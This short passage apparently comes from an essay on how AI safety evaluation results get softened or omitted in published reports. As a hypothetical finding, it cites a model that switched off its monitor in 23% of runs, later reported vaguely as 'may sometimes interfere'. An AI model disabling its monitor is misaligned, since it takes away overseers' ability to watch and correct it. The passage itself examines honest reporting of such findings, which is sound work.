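An AI reviewer could help with several of these, particularly milder wording and dropped results, if someone outside the company had tested how well it finds them.

None of these checks reliably catches authors who write "may sometimes interfere" because they expect a dispute over "switched off the monitor in 23% of runs". The registered plan, the draft and the published report could all match. A second reader might think the wording weak but couldn't tell whether the authors chose it out of caution or fear. The checks also can't reveal a test that nobody proposed, perhaps because the evaluator expected the company to refuse.
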